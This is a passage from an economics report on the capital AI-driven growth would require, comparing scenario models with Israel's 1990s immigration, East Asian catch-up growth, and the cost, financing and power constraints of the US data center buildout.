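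GDP and the average wage both rise with ε, and the wage is more sensitive to it. The pattern is the same but smaller in the substantial scenario, where the GDP gain ranges from 6.4 to 10 percent and the wage effect from −1.6 to +5.6 percent.

Wages respond so strongly because workers and owners of capital divide the productivity gain between them. For small changes in this model,

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × wage increase + 0.4 × rental rate increase

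If capital is plentiful enough that its rental rate stays the same, workers receive the whole gain. When scarcity raises the rental rate, each 1 percent increase lowers the wage by about two thirds of a percent, and a large enough increase leaves workers worse off than they would be without AI. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

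Wages are most at risk when AI replaces many people but costs only slightly less than they did. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, AI has the abilities of the substantial scenario, job losses are as heavy as in the extreme one, and ε is 1. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

If capital becomes scarce enough, firms switch tasks back from AI to people. Suppose AI does a task for half of what a worker costs. If the rental rate of capital then doubles relative to the wage, the two cost the same, and any further increase makes the worker cheaper. This limits how far a capital shortage can hurt wages, because demand for workers recovers once machines cost too much. In the extreme scenario, AI starts out at less than half the cost of a worker, so the rental rate would have to rise by about 123 percent relative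 to the average wage before firms switched back. With ε at 1, it rises by about 47 percent. In the version of the model without unemployment, a 123 percent rise would require an ε below roughly 0.4. Firms are therefore not yet switching back in the case where wages fall by 9 percent.

### Whether anyone could finance that much capital

Korinek and colleagues do not report how much investment their scenarios require. This report estimates it roughly by applying the percentage increase in capital to a stock worth 3.5 years of GDP, based on their capital-output ratio. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the model's GDP without AI in January 2030 as $33.56 trillion, so the stock is worth about $117 trillion. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, states GDP in 2025 prices, so both figures are in 2025 dollars.

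| Scenario | Extra capital by 2030 | In years of GDP | Extra investment per year from mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $3 trillion | 0.1 | 2% of GDP |
| Substantial | $16 trillion | 0.5 | 14% of GDP |
| Extreme, ε = 1 | $39 trillion | 1.2 | 34% of GDP |
| Extreme, ε = 3 | $66 trillion | 2.0 | 56% of GDP |

This extra investment comes on top of the 24.5 percent of GDP that the economy needs to invest anyway. The modest scenario is easy to finance. The substantial scenario would bring total investment to nearly 40 percent of GDP, which is very high but conceivable with foreign financing. The extreme scenario would bring it to about 80 percent. These figures exclude depreciation of the extra capital, which would add several percentage points in the extreme scenario.

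The average also doesn't show that about half of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario arrives in the final year, 2029. If capital follows the same timetable, investors would have to add capital worth almost a year of GDP in that year. Together with ordinary investment, that would take roughly everything the country produces in 2029, leaving little or nothing for consumption.

Extra income from AI pays for only part of this. Suppose GDP were already 32 percent above its normal path in mid-2026 and stayed there. If people kept investing 24.5 percent of GDP, the additional investment would enlarge the capital stock by about 8 percent by 2030, far short of 56 percent. Owners of capital could save more, since they receive nearly the entire gain in GDP. But their extra income in 2030 equals about 33 percent of GDP without AI, so even saving all of it would not cover investment of 56 percent. The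 rest would have to come from abroad or from people consuming less.

Automation could also weaken its own funding if it cuts the wages that people save from. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving out of the income from machines and AI workers is enough to finance further automation without workers' savings. A shift of income from workers to owners can bring that point closer even if output does not rise. In the extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is about the same as it would be without AI and capital income is 81 percent higher, so falling wages do not shrink total savings, and the difficulty by 2030 is the large amount of investment needed.

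The model can produce such large numbers because its capital stock follows a supply rule instead of depending on people's decisions about how much to save. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer soon want to spend some of that wealth now, and they postpone spending only for a high return. With the value of θ that Moll and colleagues use, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the required return by two points. If people expected growth of 15 percent to last, they would want a net return about 27 points above normal, but in the extreme scenario the return rises by only 1.8 points. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many cognitive workers would not expect to get richer and might save more out of fear for their jobs. Korinek and colleagues accept that linking the return to growth could raise the return substantially, and they plan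 to add the link.

The scenarios might be less demanding than they look, mainly because the model does not require domestic savers to provide the money. A country with unusually good uses for capital could attract a lot of it from abroad. Foreign owners would then collect part of the return, so Americans' incomes would rise by less than US GDP.

The model also has just one kind of capital, so any capital can do any job, as if an empty office could serve as a data center. The model therefore understates how much new equipment firms would have to buy. A single kind of capital also has a single price, so if computing equipment keeps getting cheaper, a given amount of it will cost less than the table suggests.

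On balance, the results for an ε of 1 are a better guide to the extreme scenario in 2030 than those for an ε of 3. Even with an ε of 1, the scenario requires extra investment equal to a third of GDP every year. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the model thought the most extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The capital requirement supports that reading for 2030, though a larger capital stock could make similar gains possible later.

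Investors would also have to commit their money early. A project that takes three years to build has to start by the beginning of 2027 to be in use at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their three scenarios emerges after 2027, so investors would be committing while the economic data still looked much the same in each.

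## How capital responded to past surges in labor and investment

Israel in the 1990s is the closest real case of a country suddenly gaining many highly educated workers. In late 1989 the Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on Jewish emigration, and a change in US policy made it harder for the emigrants to settle in America. By the end of 1997 more than 710,000 of them had moved to Israel, enlarging its working-age population by over 15 percent. Almost half came in 1990 and 1991. The timing depended on Soviet politics rather than the Israeli job market, so economists can treat the episode as a natural experiment.

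### Soviet immigrants in Israel

*Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel* (Cohen and Hsieh, 2000) reports that about 60 percent of the immigrants had some college education, roughly twice the share among Israeli Jews in 1990. Those who came by 1993 included 57,000 engineers, while Israel had only 30,000 in 1989. In standard theory, such an influx lowers wages and raises the return to capital until new investment brings both back to their old levels.

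Israel broadly followed this pattern. The return to capital rose sharply from 1989 to 1992 and fell back to its 1989 level by 1997. Firms raised their yearly investment in machinery and equipment from 11 percent of the existing stock in 1989 to 19 percent in 1994. Most of the money came from abroad. The current account deficit, roughly what a country borrows from foreigners in a year, grew by 8 percent of GDP between 1989 and 1996. Real wages of native Jewish men, which had grown by about 7 percent a year in the 1980s, fell by 5.3 percent from 1989 to 1991 and then grew by about 2 percent a year.

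Cohen and Hsieh compared these events with a simulation. In their model, output follows a Cobb-Douglas production function with a capital share of 0.3, the country can borrow at a fixed interest rate of 5 percent, and firms face extra costs if they hire or invest quickly.

| | Observed in Israel | Simulated effect of immigration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Native wages, adjusted for productivity | −20%, 1989–91 | Almost −8% in the first year |
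| Recovery of those wages | Complete by 1997 | 1% below the old level in 1998 |
| Return to capital | Larger and more gradual rise | +3 percentage points |
| Yearly investment relative to the capital stock | +8 points (machinery and equipment) | +1.6 points |
| Current account deficit relative to GDP | +8 points, 1989–96 | +6 points, 1989–96 |

The timing fits well, but most of the observed changes are larger than predicted. Cohen and Hsieh attribute the difference to a productivity boom that happened to coincide with the first wave of immigrants. They consider other explanations for the investment boom less likely, because investment rose during the 1991 Gulf War, which should have discouraged investors, and began to taper off in 1994, even though the 1993 peace accords should have encouraged them.

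Cohen and Hsieh divide wages by an index of technology, which rose by about 14 percent from 1989 to 1991 and fell by 11 percent from 1992 to 1997. Most of the 20 percent fall in their wage measure comes from technology growing faster than pay, and about half of the recovery comes from the later decline in the index. A shortage of machinery explains little even of the simulated 8 percent fall. In a Cobb-Douglas function with these shares, the first year's 4.7 percent increase in workers would lower wages by only 1.4 percent if the capital stock stayed fixed. The rest of the simulated fall reflects the cost of absorbing so many new employees at once.

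Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, see no clear break in average wages. New immigrants earned about half as much as Israelis with similar schooling and experience, so Eckstein and Weiss count each immigrant as correspondingly less than one full worker. With that adjustment, capital per worker stayed roughly constant. On this reading, the effective supply of labor rose gradually as immigrants learned Hebrew and found better jobs, which gave investors time to keep up.

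Their figures also show that Israel's capital stock grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1982 to 1989, by 3.7 percent from 1989 to 1993 and by 7.2 percent from 1993 to 1997. If capital would otherwise have kept growing by 3.3 percent a year, it was less than 2 percent above that path in 1993, when immigrants had already added about 11 percent to the labor force. By 1997 it was 18 percent above, roughly in proportion to the number of new workers. Most of the extra capital therefore came at least four years after the first immigrants. In the meantime, some factories ran extra shifts and more people shared each apartment.

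The two studies disagree about wages, but both find that investment rose enough to match the larger workforce. The return to capital fell from its peak to its old level in about five years. At the textbook speed of 4.2 percent a year, domestic saving alone would have closed only about a fifth of the gap in that time. Foreign lending accounted for much of the faster decline, although the fall in productivity after 1992 also pushed the return down.

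The longer-run effects are harder to separate from other events. Brezis and Krugman (1996) argue that wages could eventually be higher than before the immigration if a larger economy is also more productive. They add that optimism or pessimism about absorbing immigrants could then be self-fulfilling, because immigrants go where wages are good. Razin (2018), in *Israel's Immigration Story*, credits the immigrants with raising productivity, helped by the boom in information technology. Simulations by Beenstock and Fisher (1997), in *The macroeconomic effects of immigration*, suggest that without the immigrants Israel would have had considerably lower GDP and investment but higher real wages. In their account, the owners of capital gained most from the immigration.

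### Skilled people in unskilled jobs

The Israeli case is a better test of a surge in labor than of a surge in skilled work, because many of the immigrants did not do skilled work at first. In 1990, more than half of employed immigrants worked in manufacturing, in construction or as unskilled laborers, though the survey sample for that year is small. The share was still 41 percent in 1997. An immigrant's occupation in the Soviet Union barely predicted their occupation in Israel in 1994.

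Cohen and Hsieh calculated that in 1996–97 immigration added 1.8 times the average amount of labor to the occupations of native Israeli men with the least schooling, but only 0.8 times the average to the occupations of those with at least 16 years of schooling. This explains why the extra pay that Israelis earned for each year of education stayed at 9 to 10 percent. If the immigrant engineers had all worked as engineers from the start, engineers' pay would probably have fallen.

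Like the displaced cognitive workers in the tenfold example, the immigrants had to move to other work, and they did so quickly. By 1992 they were as likely as other Israelis to be working or looking for work, and unemployment among immigrant men fell from 41 percent in 1990 to 7 percent in 1995. The immigrants' pay recovered more slowly. Eckstein and Weiss predict that a highly skilled immigrant who arrived at age 30 would start at 60 percent of the wage of an equivalent Israeli and reach only 84 percent by age 55.

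Displaced American professionals would at least know the language and the local employers, but there would be far more of them. Immigrants were about a seventh of Israel's enlarged labor force, while more than half of all workers would change occupation even in the most favorable version of the tenfold example.

### Catch-up growth in East Asia and China

Israel had to enlarge its capital stock by about a sixth, while Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and later China took decades to enlarge theirs many times over. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) compares these four economies from the year in which each reached an income of about $3,100 per person in 2021 prices. Japan reached it in 1950, Taiwan in 1961, South Korea in 1972 and China in 1995. Nearly 30 years after their respective starting years, China, Japan and Taiwan had almost the same income per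 person, and South Korea's was somewhat higher.

Income per person in China rose from 2.6 percent of the US level in 1978 to 30 percent in 2023. It grew about 5.6 percent a year faster than in the United States, or roughly 7 percent a year in all. Growth exceeded 10 percent in the best years, but the average is below the low end of Amodei's range. In the 2023 version of their paper, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also slowed substantially after about 25 years as middle-income economies. They now project that US output will be growing faster than China's by 2034.

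Investment reached about 40 percent of GDP in China, somewhat more than in the other three at the same stage. The tenfold example and the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario both need roughly that share, and the East Asian experience shows that a country can sustain it for many years. Even with a capital supply elasticity of 1, the extreme scenario would need close to 60 percent, well above the East Asian rates.

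Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then asked whether a very simple growth model could reproduce China's record. Their model has one kind of output, produced according to

Y = K^0.5 × (A × L)^0.5

where A is the level of technology. People look ahead and choose how much to save. China's technology starts far behind that of the United States and catches up along the path that the data show, while the model determines investment.

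The gradual catch-up in technology is essential. Earlier models of this kind treated poor countries as having modern technology but hardly any machines, so they typically produced returns to capital of about 500 percent and unrealistic investment rates. If technology improves slowly instead, people have a strong reason to build more capital only as they become able to use it well. With this change, the model closely tracks China's income per person from 1978 to 2023 and roughly matches the level of investment until 2008.

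The model's close fit for income is a weak test of the theory. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take productivity from the data, set the initial capital stock to reproduce China's income in 1978, and choose whichever base year for the productivity series gives the best fit. Investment and the return to capital are a more informative test, because the researchers did not adjust the model to match them. The model fits both well for the first 30 years but worse afterward.

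After 2008, China invested more than the model predicts and earned a lower return. Part of the gap may be statistical error, since one correction lowers the 2016 investment rate by about seven percentage points. Local governments also borrowed heavily for projects with low returns, and political priorities shaped many investment decisions. Total investment can therefore overstate how much useful capital a country has gained. A government that rushed to finance data centers and power plants could make similar mistakes.

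The same researchers estimate that rising productivity accounts for 80 percent of the growth in China's income per person between 1978 and 2023. China needed high investment to use new methods, but without those methods the return to capital would have fallen much sooner. A country of geniuses would also raise the return to capital, but its effect would be narrower. Better technology made China's farms, building sites, factories and offices more productive, whereas extra cognitive work would leave other labor as scarce as before unless it led to inventions that save such labor.

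China's firms also had the advantage that they could copy methods and buy machines that already existed elsewhere, while firms in leading economies transformed by AI would have to develop many of theirs first. AI workers could speed up this development. If they produced a large backlog of good designs, the rest of the economy might then catch up to those designs much as China caught up with richer countries.

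### How AI workers differ from immigrants

Moll and Imas argue that AI is different from suddenly adding a million workers to the economy. The most obvious difference is scale. Israel needed about 15 percent more capital than it would otherwise have had, spread over eight years. In the tenfold example, the capital stock has to roughly double or even quadruple. Some forecasts go further. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, points out that a decade of 20 percent annual growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. No historical case comes close enough to test how capital would respond to growth that fast.

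The United States would also find it harder to raise finance than Israel did. Israel was small and had borrowed heavily before, with a current account deficit that averaged 6.3 percent of national income from 1964 to 1980. If foreigners increased their lending to the United States by 8 percent of GDP, as they did for Israel, that would cover a little over half of the extra investment in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario and less than a quarter in the extreme scenario with an elasticity of 1.

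Immigrants could do whatever work was scarce, including building the houses and factories that a larger population needed, while AI workers without robots cannot do physical work. But AI workers would be useful in skilled jobs immediately, because they would not need years to learn a language or prove their qualifications. The pressure on professional salaries, which Israel largely escaped, would therefore come sooner, and so would the demand for complementary capital.

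Immigrants also spend money. They set off a housing boom in Israel in 1991 and 1992. *A Macroeconomic Experiment in Mass Immigration* (Hercowitz and Yashiv, 2002) finds that employment among native Israelis did not fall until about a year after immigrants arrived. It attributes the delay to the immigrants' spending, which increased the demand for labor at first. AI workers need no housing, so more of the new investment could go into productive equipment. But they also buy nothing for themselves, and the people they replace may have less to spend.

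Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold. One is that someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. The others are that automation is fast across the whole economy, spending stays high on whatever AI automates, no AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value, and technology advances explosively because AI takes over research.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas calculates how weak demand could become. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, while owners of capital spend 20 cents. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people buy only slightly more because they already have most of what they want. If owners' savings lie idle, output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before. To keep output at its old level,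 investment would have to rise from 15 to over 50 percent of output, which Imas considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects.

Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy. Labor's share is unlikely to fall so far so quickly, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably act first, for instance by giving everyone a stake in the income from capital. The capital shortage is another reason to expect this. In Imas's example, the economy shrinks because owners save more than firms can profitably invest, but the extreme scenario would require investment of more than half of GDP. While capital is that scarce, firms could use the owners' savings to build more of it. Weak demand is therefore a risk mainly for later, once firms have built most of the capital, although they would still hold back earlier if they doubted that anyone would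 eventually buy what the new plants produced.

Finally, the immigrants to Israel could join an additional shift in an existing factory and start work before the extra capital arrived. An AI worker, however, cannot start until someone has built the chips it runs on and connected them to electricity.

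## The chips, buildings and electricity that AI workers need

Engineers measure a data center's size by the electricity it can draw. The largest AI sites draw about a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

### From a gigawatt to a workforce

*Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution study by the finance economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), starts from a 200-megawatt data center campus. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power. The rest runs about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips at 142 kilowatts each. Each rack holds 72 chips, so a gigawatt, enough for five such campuses, runs about 420,000 chips. Each chip can do roughly 5 quadrillion calculations a second at the 8-bit precision common in running AI models, so a gigawatt of them can do about 2 × 10²¹ a second.

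An AI model processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. Producing one token takes about two calculations for every parameter the model uses. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on the personal website 01.me, assumes that an AI worker writes 100 tokens a second, or 57.6 million in a 160-hour month. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, one worker needs 2 × 10¹³ calculations a second.

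Chips seldom run near their peak rate when generating text, because they spend much of the time fetching data from memory. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by raw speed. The table assumes that chips run at 5 or 10 percent of their peak rate, which are round figures. The model sizes are also round assumptions, because the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models.

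| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 40 billion | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| Share of peak calculating rate | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| AI workers running at once, per chip | 63 | 25 | 2.5 |
| AI workers running at once, per GW | 26 million | 11 million | 1.1 million |
| Full-time equivalents per GW | 111 million | 44 million | 4.4 million |
| Full-time equivalents per GW if a fifth of capacity does this work | 22 million | 9 million | 0.9 million |

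An AI worker that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, which explains the difference between the fourth and fifth rows. The last row is more realistic because companies also use their chips to train new models and answer ordinary chatbot questions, and they keep some in reserve for busy hours.

Published estimates vary even more. 01.me counted only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods starts from customers' spending on AI services, about $90 billion a year, so it measures demand more than computing capacity. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only for the narrow set of tasks AI could then do.

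Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027 and multiplied that by the number of AI agents each chip can run. With the most capable models of autumn 2026, those chips would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the figure would be 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

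All these figures measure hours worked, which are a poor guide to output. An agent writing 100 tokens a second is far faster than any typist, but an hour of its work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Counting AI workers also assumes that they can do the job.

### The cost of an AI worker

Van Nieuwerburgh's campus figures scale up to about $41 billion per gigawatt. Computing equipment accounts for $28 billion of that, buildings for $11 billion and additional power infrastructure for $2 billion. Other estimates range from $36 billion, by analysts at the research firm Bernstein, to $60–80 billion, by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*.

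A gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $9.5 billion a year, assuming that computing equipment lasts five years, everything else lasts 25, owners require the normal net return of 6.5 percent, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity makes up only $0.7 billion of this, so an owner can pay much more for power if it gets the chips running sooner. If the computing equipment is obsolete after three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion.

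With a fifth of the capacity in use for this work, the hardware for a full-time AI worker costs about $430 a year on the small model, $1,070 on the medium one and $10,700 on the large one. All three are less than the $100,000 a year that a skilled American might cost an employer.

Customers currently pay much more than these hardware costs. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware did paid work at the prices AI companies charged software developers in October 2026, revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over a fifth of their 140 million to 700 million workers, that is roughly $40,000 to $90,000 per full-time worker, if the low revenue figure goes with the low worker count and the high figure with the high count. 01.me's revenue and headcount imply about $13,000. The prices also have to cover research, training and profit, and the hardware calculation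 probably overstates how much work the chips can do, because it ignores the computing needed to read long documents. Still, prices should be well above costs while compute is scarce, just as the rental rate of capital doubles in the tenfold example before new machines arrive.

The tenfold example requires additional cognitive work equal to nine times what Americans now do, or the work of about 900 million full-time workers. That takes 41 GW with the small model, 101 GW with the medium one and about 1,000 GW with the large one, again assuming a fifth of capacity is in use. At $41 billion per GW, that costs $1.7 trillion, $4.2 trillion or $42 trillion. The capital stock must also almost double, which requires more than $100 trillion of additional machines and buildings of every kind. The AI workers' own equipment therefore costs less than half as much as the capital needed to make full use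 of them with the large model, and less than 5% as much with the other two.

### The size of the buildout

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that companies will complete 183 GW of US data centers by 2032 and another 118 GW after that. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. Work on the later projects and rising costs bring total investment over 2025–32 to about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Goldman Sachs's baseline estimate is $7.6 trillion for 2026–31, a similar amount per year.

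Van Nieuwerburgh equates 200 megawatts with the electricity use of 170,000 average households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts running continuously would use as much electricity as 155 million homes, more than the country has.

The comparison with earlier investment booms comes from *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, 许's Chinese news account of a podcast in which Van Nieuwerburgh discussed the study.

| US investment boom | Average investment per year, share of GDP |
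|---|---|
| AI data centers, 2025–32 (projected) | 3.6% |
| Railroads, 1870–90 | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 1.1% |
| Canals | 0.7% |
| Electrification | 0.5% |

The historical figures depend on which years and which spending are counted. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put electrification at 1.1 percent and highways at 1.6 percent. The AI figure, unlike the historical ones, is a forecast, but it does not depend much on growth. If real GDP grew by 4 percent a year, the AI share would still be about 3 percent.

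An investment rate of 3.6 percent of GDP is large for one industry, but the substantial case in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios requires extra investment of about 14 percent of GDP. The spending also has to continue, because computing equipment needs replacing much sooner than railroads and canals, which lasted for decades. If the equipment lasts five years, replacing it across 183 GW of capacity would cost about $1 trillion a year at today's prices, or 3 percent of GDP, even if no new sites were built.

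### From cash flow to debt

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the five companies' capital expenditure from company filings and forecasts. The combined total was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, reached $381 billion in 2025 and should be about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will be $1.09 trillion in 2027. That equals 19 percent of all private fixed investment in the United States, compared with 3 percent in 2022, although the companies' totals include some spending abroad.

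Until recently these companies could pay for their data centers with cash from their other businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026, for the first time, their combined capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, describes the same shift from cash flow to debt. Morgan Stanley expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the large cloud companies need over 2025–28. About $800 billion of that outside money would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks.

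For its Hyperion project, for example, Meta planned a data center of about 2 GW and then sold 80 percent of the project to outside investors. A company set up for the project borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion. That is about $15 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for buildings and power alone, so the $30 billion presumably excludes most of the chips. Meta rents the site under a series of four-year leases. If it doesn't renew, it must cover part of any fall in the site's value. Because Meta owns only a minority of the project, the debt does not appear on its balance sheet.

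Such arrangements let pension funds, insurers and banks invest in data centers, which widens the pool of savings well beyond five companies. But when debt covers 90 percent of a project's value, a 10 percent fall in cash flow can wipe out the owners' stake, and any further fall causes losses for the lenders. According to 许, companies have already issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through such structures, and banks hold about half of it. Van Nieuwerburgh worries that nobody can easily see who would bear the losses, though he doesn't conclude that AI is a bubble.

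How long investors keep lending will depend on revenue. At $9.5 billion per gigawatt, 183 GW would cost about $1.7 trillion a year to own and run. Li and Bye note that the leading AI developers would reach annual revenue of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept up their recent fivefold growth. Few industries of any size have sustained that pace for long, and slower growth would make lenders cautious well before 2032.

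Wachter and Wachter read the spending as evidence of what the companies expect. They calculate that the investment planned through 2027 breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That rise alone would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. With further jumps of the same size, the gain reaches 58 points. They assume that world investors will supply any amount of capital at a given return, which is the most favorable case in the Anthropic Institute's model. Companies can also be wrong about future profits, as investors in telecommunications were in the late 1990s, so the planned investment is good evidence of their ambition but weaker evidence of future growth.

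### The slowest link

For chips due by the end of 2027, memory is the tightest constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Li and Bye based their projection of chip output on shipments of this memory because it limits how many chips manufacturers can finish.

Agents make the shortage worse. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of what agents read is text they have already seen. The system keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid recalculating them each time, so a long task can occupy a lot of memory while doing little new calculation.

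Even so, the supply of computing capacity is growing far faster than any other part of the capital stock. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and 72 percent of the capacity installed since 2022 has gone to the United States. If an economy could expand its factories and power plants this quickly, it would have almost no capital bottleneck.

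Buildings and power cannot keep that pace. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that securing grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years, and that electricity, more than land or network connections, is the binding constraint in many locations. Developers who can't wait for the grid may generate power on site, but they then compete with electric utilities for turbines and transformers.

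In March 2026 the United States had about 50 GW of data centers in operation and 36 GW under construction, while announced and planned projects could have added as much as 200 GW by 2032. The capacity under construction was equivalent to 18 percent of those plans. Van Nieuwerburgh's later estimate of 183 GW over 2025–32 requires building about 23 GW a year on average, almost half of the capacity operating in March 2026. He also expects nearly 40 percent of the total pipeline to finish after 2032.

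Memory therefore limits the number of AI workers in the short run, and power probably becomes the limit later in the decade. Memory makers can respond to high prices by building factories, which takes a few years. Grid connections depend on utilities, regulators and local governments, so high prices do less to speed them up. If chip output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while new sites open at roughly the planned rate, there will be more chips than electricity to run them. Li and Bye note that construction and other constraints could delay the use of the hardware they count.

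### How much the buildout has added to GDP

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the effect of the construction boom so far. He measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center buildings had risen above its 2015–22 trend, then compared the economy with and without that extra spending. The extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but he estimated that the buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point.

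Imports explain most of the difference. GDP counts only what is produced inside the country. When a US company buys a $4 million rack made abroad, investment and imports both rise by $4 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so GDP does not change. Furman assumes imports supply about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and only 10 percent of the construction, or 75 percent overall. At that share, about 1 percentage point of the additional spending, which equaled 1.3 percent of GDP, went to foreign producers.

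Claims about AI's contribution to growth are often much larger. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that AI investment accounted for essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite a share of one fifth for the year ending in that quarter. When the economy grows little in a single quarter, any growing industry can seem to account for most of the growth, and counting imported equipment overstates AI's effect on domestic production.

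The rise in AI companies' share prices mattered as much as construction, because shareholders felt richer and spent more. Including this effect, Furman finds that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. If data center spending stopped and the stock gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year and a quarter point the year after. He stresses that these estimates come from a single model.

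Furman's estimate covers the demand created by building data centers but leaves out what the AI workers inside them produce, so we can learn little from it about growth once they are at work. A small effect at this stage is also normal. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports that with earlier technologies of this breadth, costs fell first, investment and adoption followed, and measurable productivity gains came last.

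His figures on other investment are more relevant to the capital shortage. Private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction spending fell by 22 percent for factories and by 13 percent each for offices and warehouses, after adjusting for costs. Some of this would have happened anyway, but Furman's account gives a reason to think data centers caused part of it. The economy was already at full employment, so additional spending on data centers pushes up interest rates and discourages other projects. The overall trade balance has barely changed, because other trade offset the surge in AI imports. In Israel, by contrast, foreign lending paid for most of the new capital. The United States has so far made room for AI largely by cutting back on other activity, including some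 construction that a country of geniuses would need later.

### More workers from the same hardware

Counts based on today's models soon go out of date, because each year's chips and software do more work with the same amount of hardware. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the raw calculating speed of the available chips grew 2.6-fold over the year, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The same amount of calculating speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents, mostly because newer chips have better memory and faster connections. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that Nvidia's GB300 achieved 20 times the performance of its older Hopper chips on one benchmark of agent work.

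Better software adds to this. Developers have learned to train smaller models that match last year's large ones, so the price of a given ability falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Earlier estimates vary with the test. One study found a 24-fold yearly decline for a set of competition mathematics problems and a threefold decline for a harder set. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year.

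These rates overstate the gain in efficiency because prices can also fall when companies accept thinner margins. But even a much slower improvement would greatly reduce the power needed. If the number of AI workers per gigawatt, at a fixed level of ability, tripled each year, the large-model case in the tenfold example would need 38 GW after three years instead of about 1,000 GW. The country already had more data center capacity than that in March 2026. With gains of this size, a delay of two or three years in building power plants matters much less than one would expect from the gigawatt figures alone.

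Falling AI costs help less when users always want the best model. As compute gets cheaper, companies tend to use it for larger models and longer chains of reasoning, and they also need compute for AI research. Amodei's geniuses would have to run on the most capable systems, at least at first. Cheaper AI is also used more, and Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Compute can therefore stay scarce and expensive for several years even as the cost of any particular task falls sharply.

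## Tasks AI does not do and how far they limit output

Even with enough chips and electricity, a country of geniuses without robots would leave many tasks to people. Economists call an essential task that stays scarce a "weak link." Michael Kremer built an early model of this idea in 1993 and named it after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

### Why spending shifts to scarce tasks

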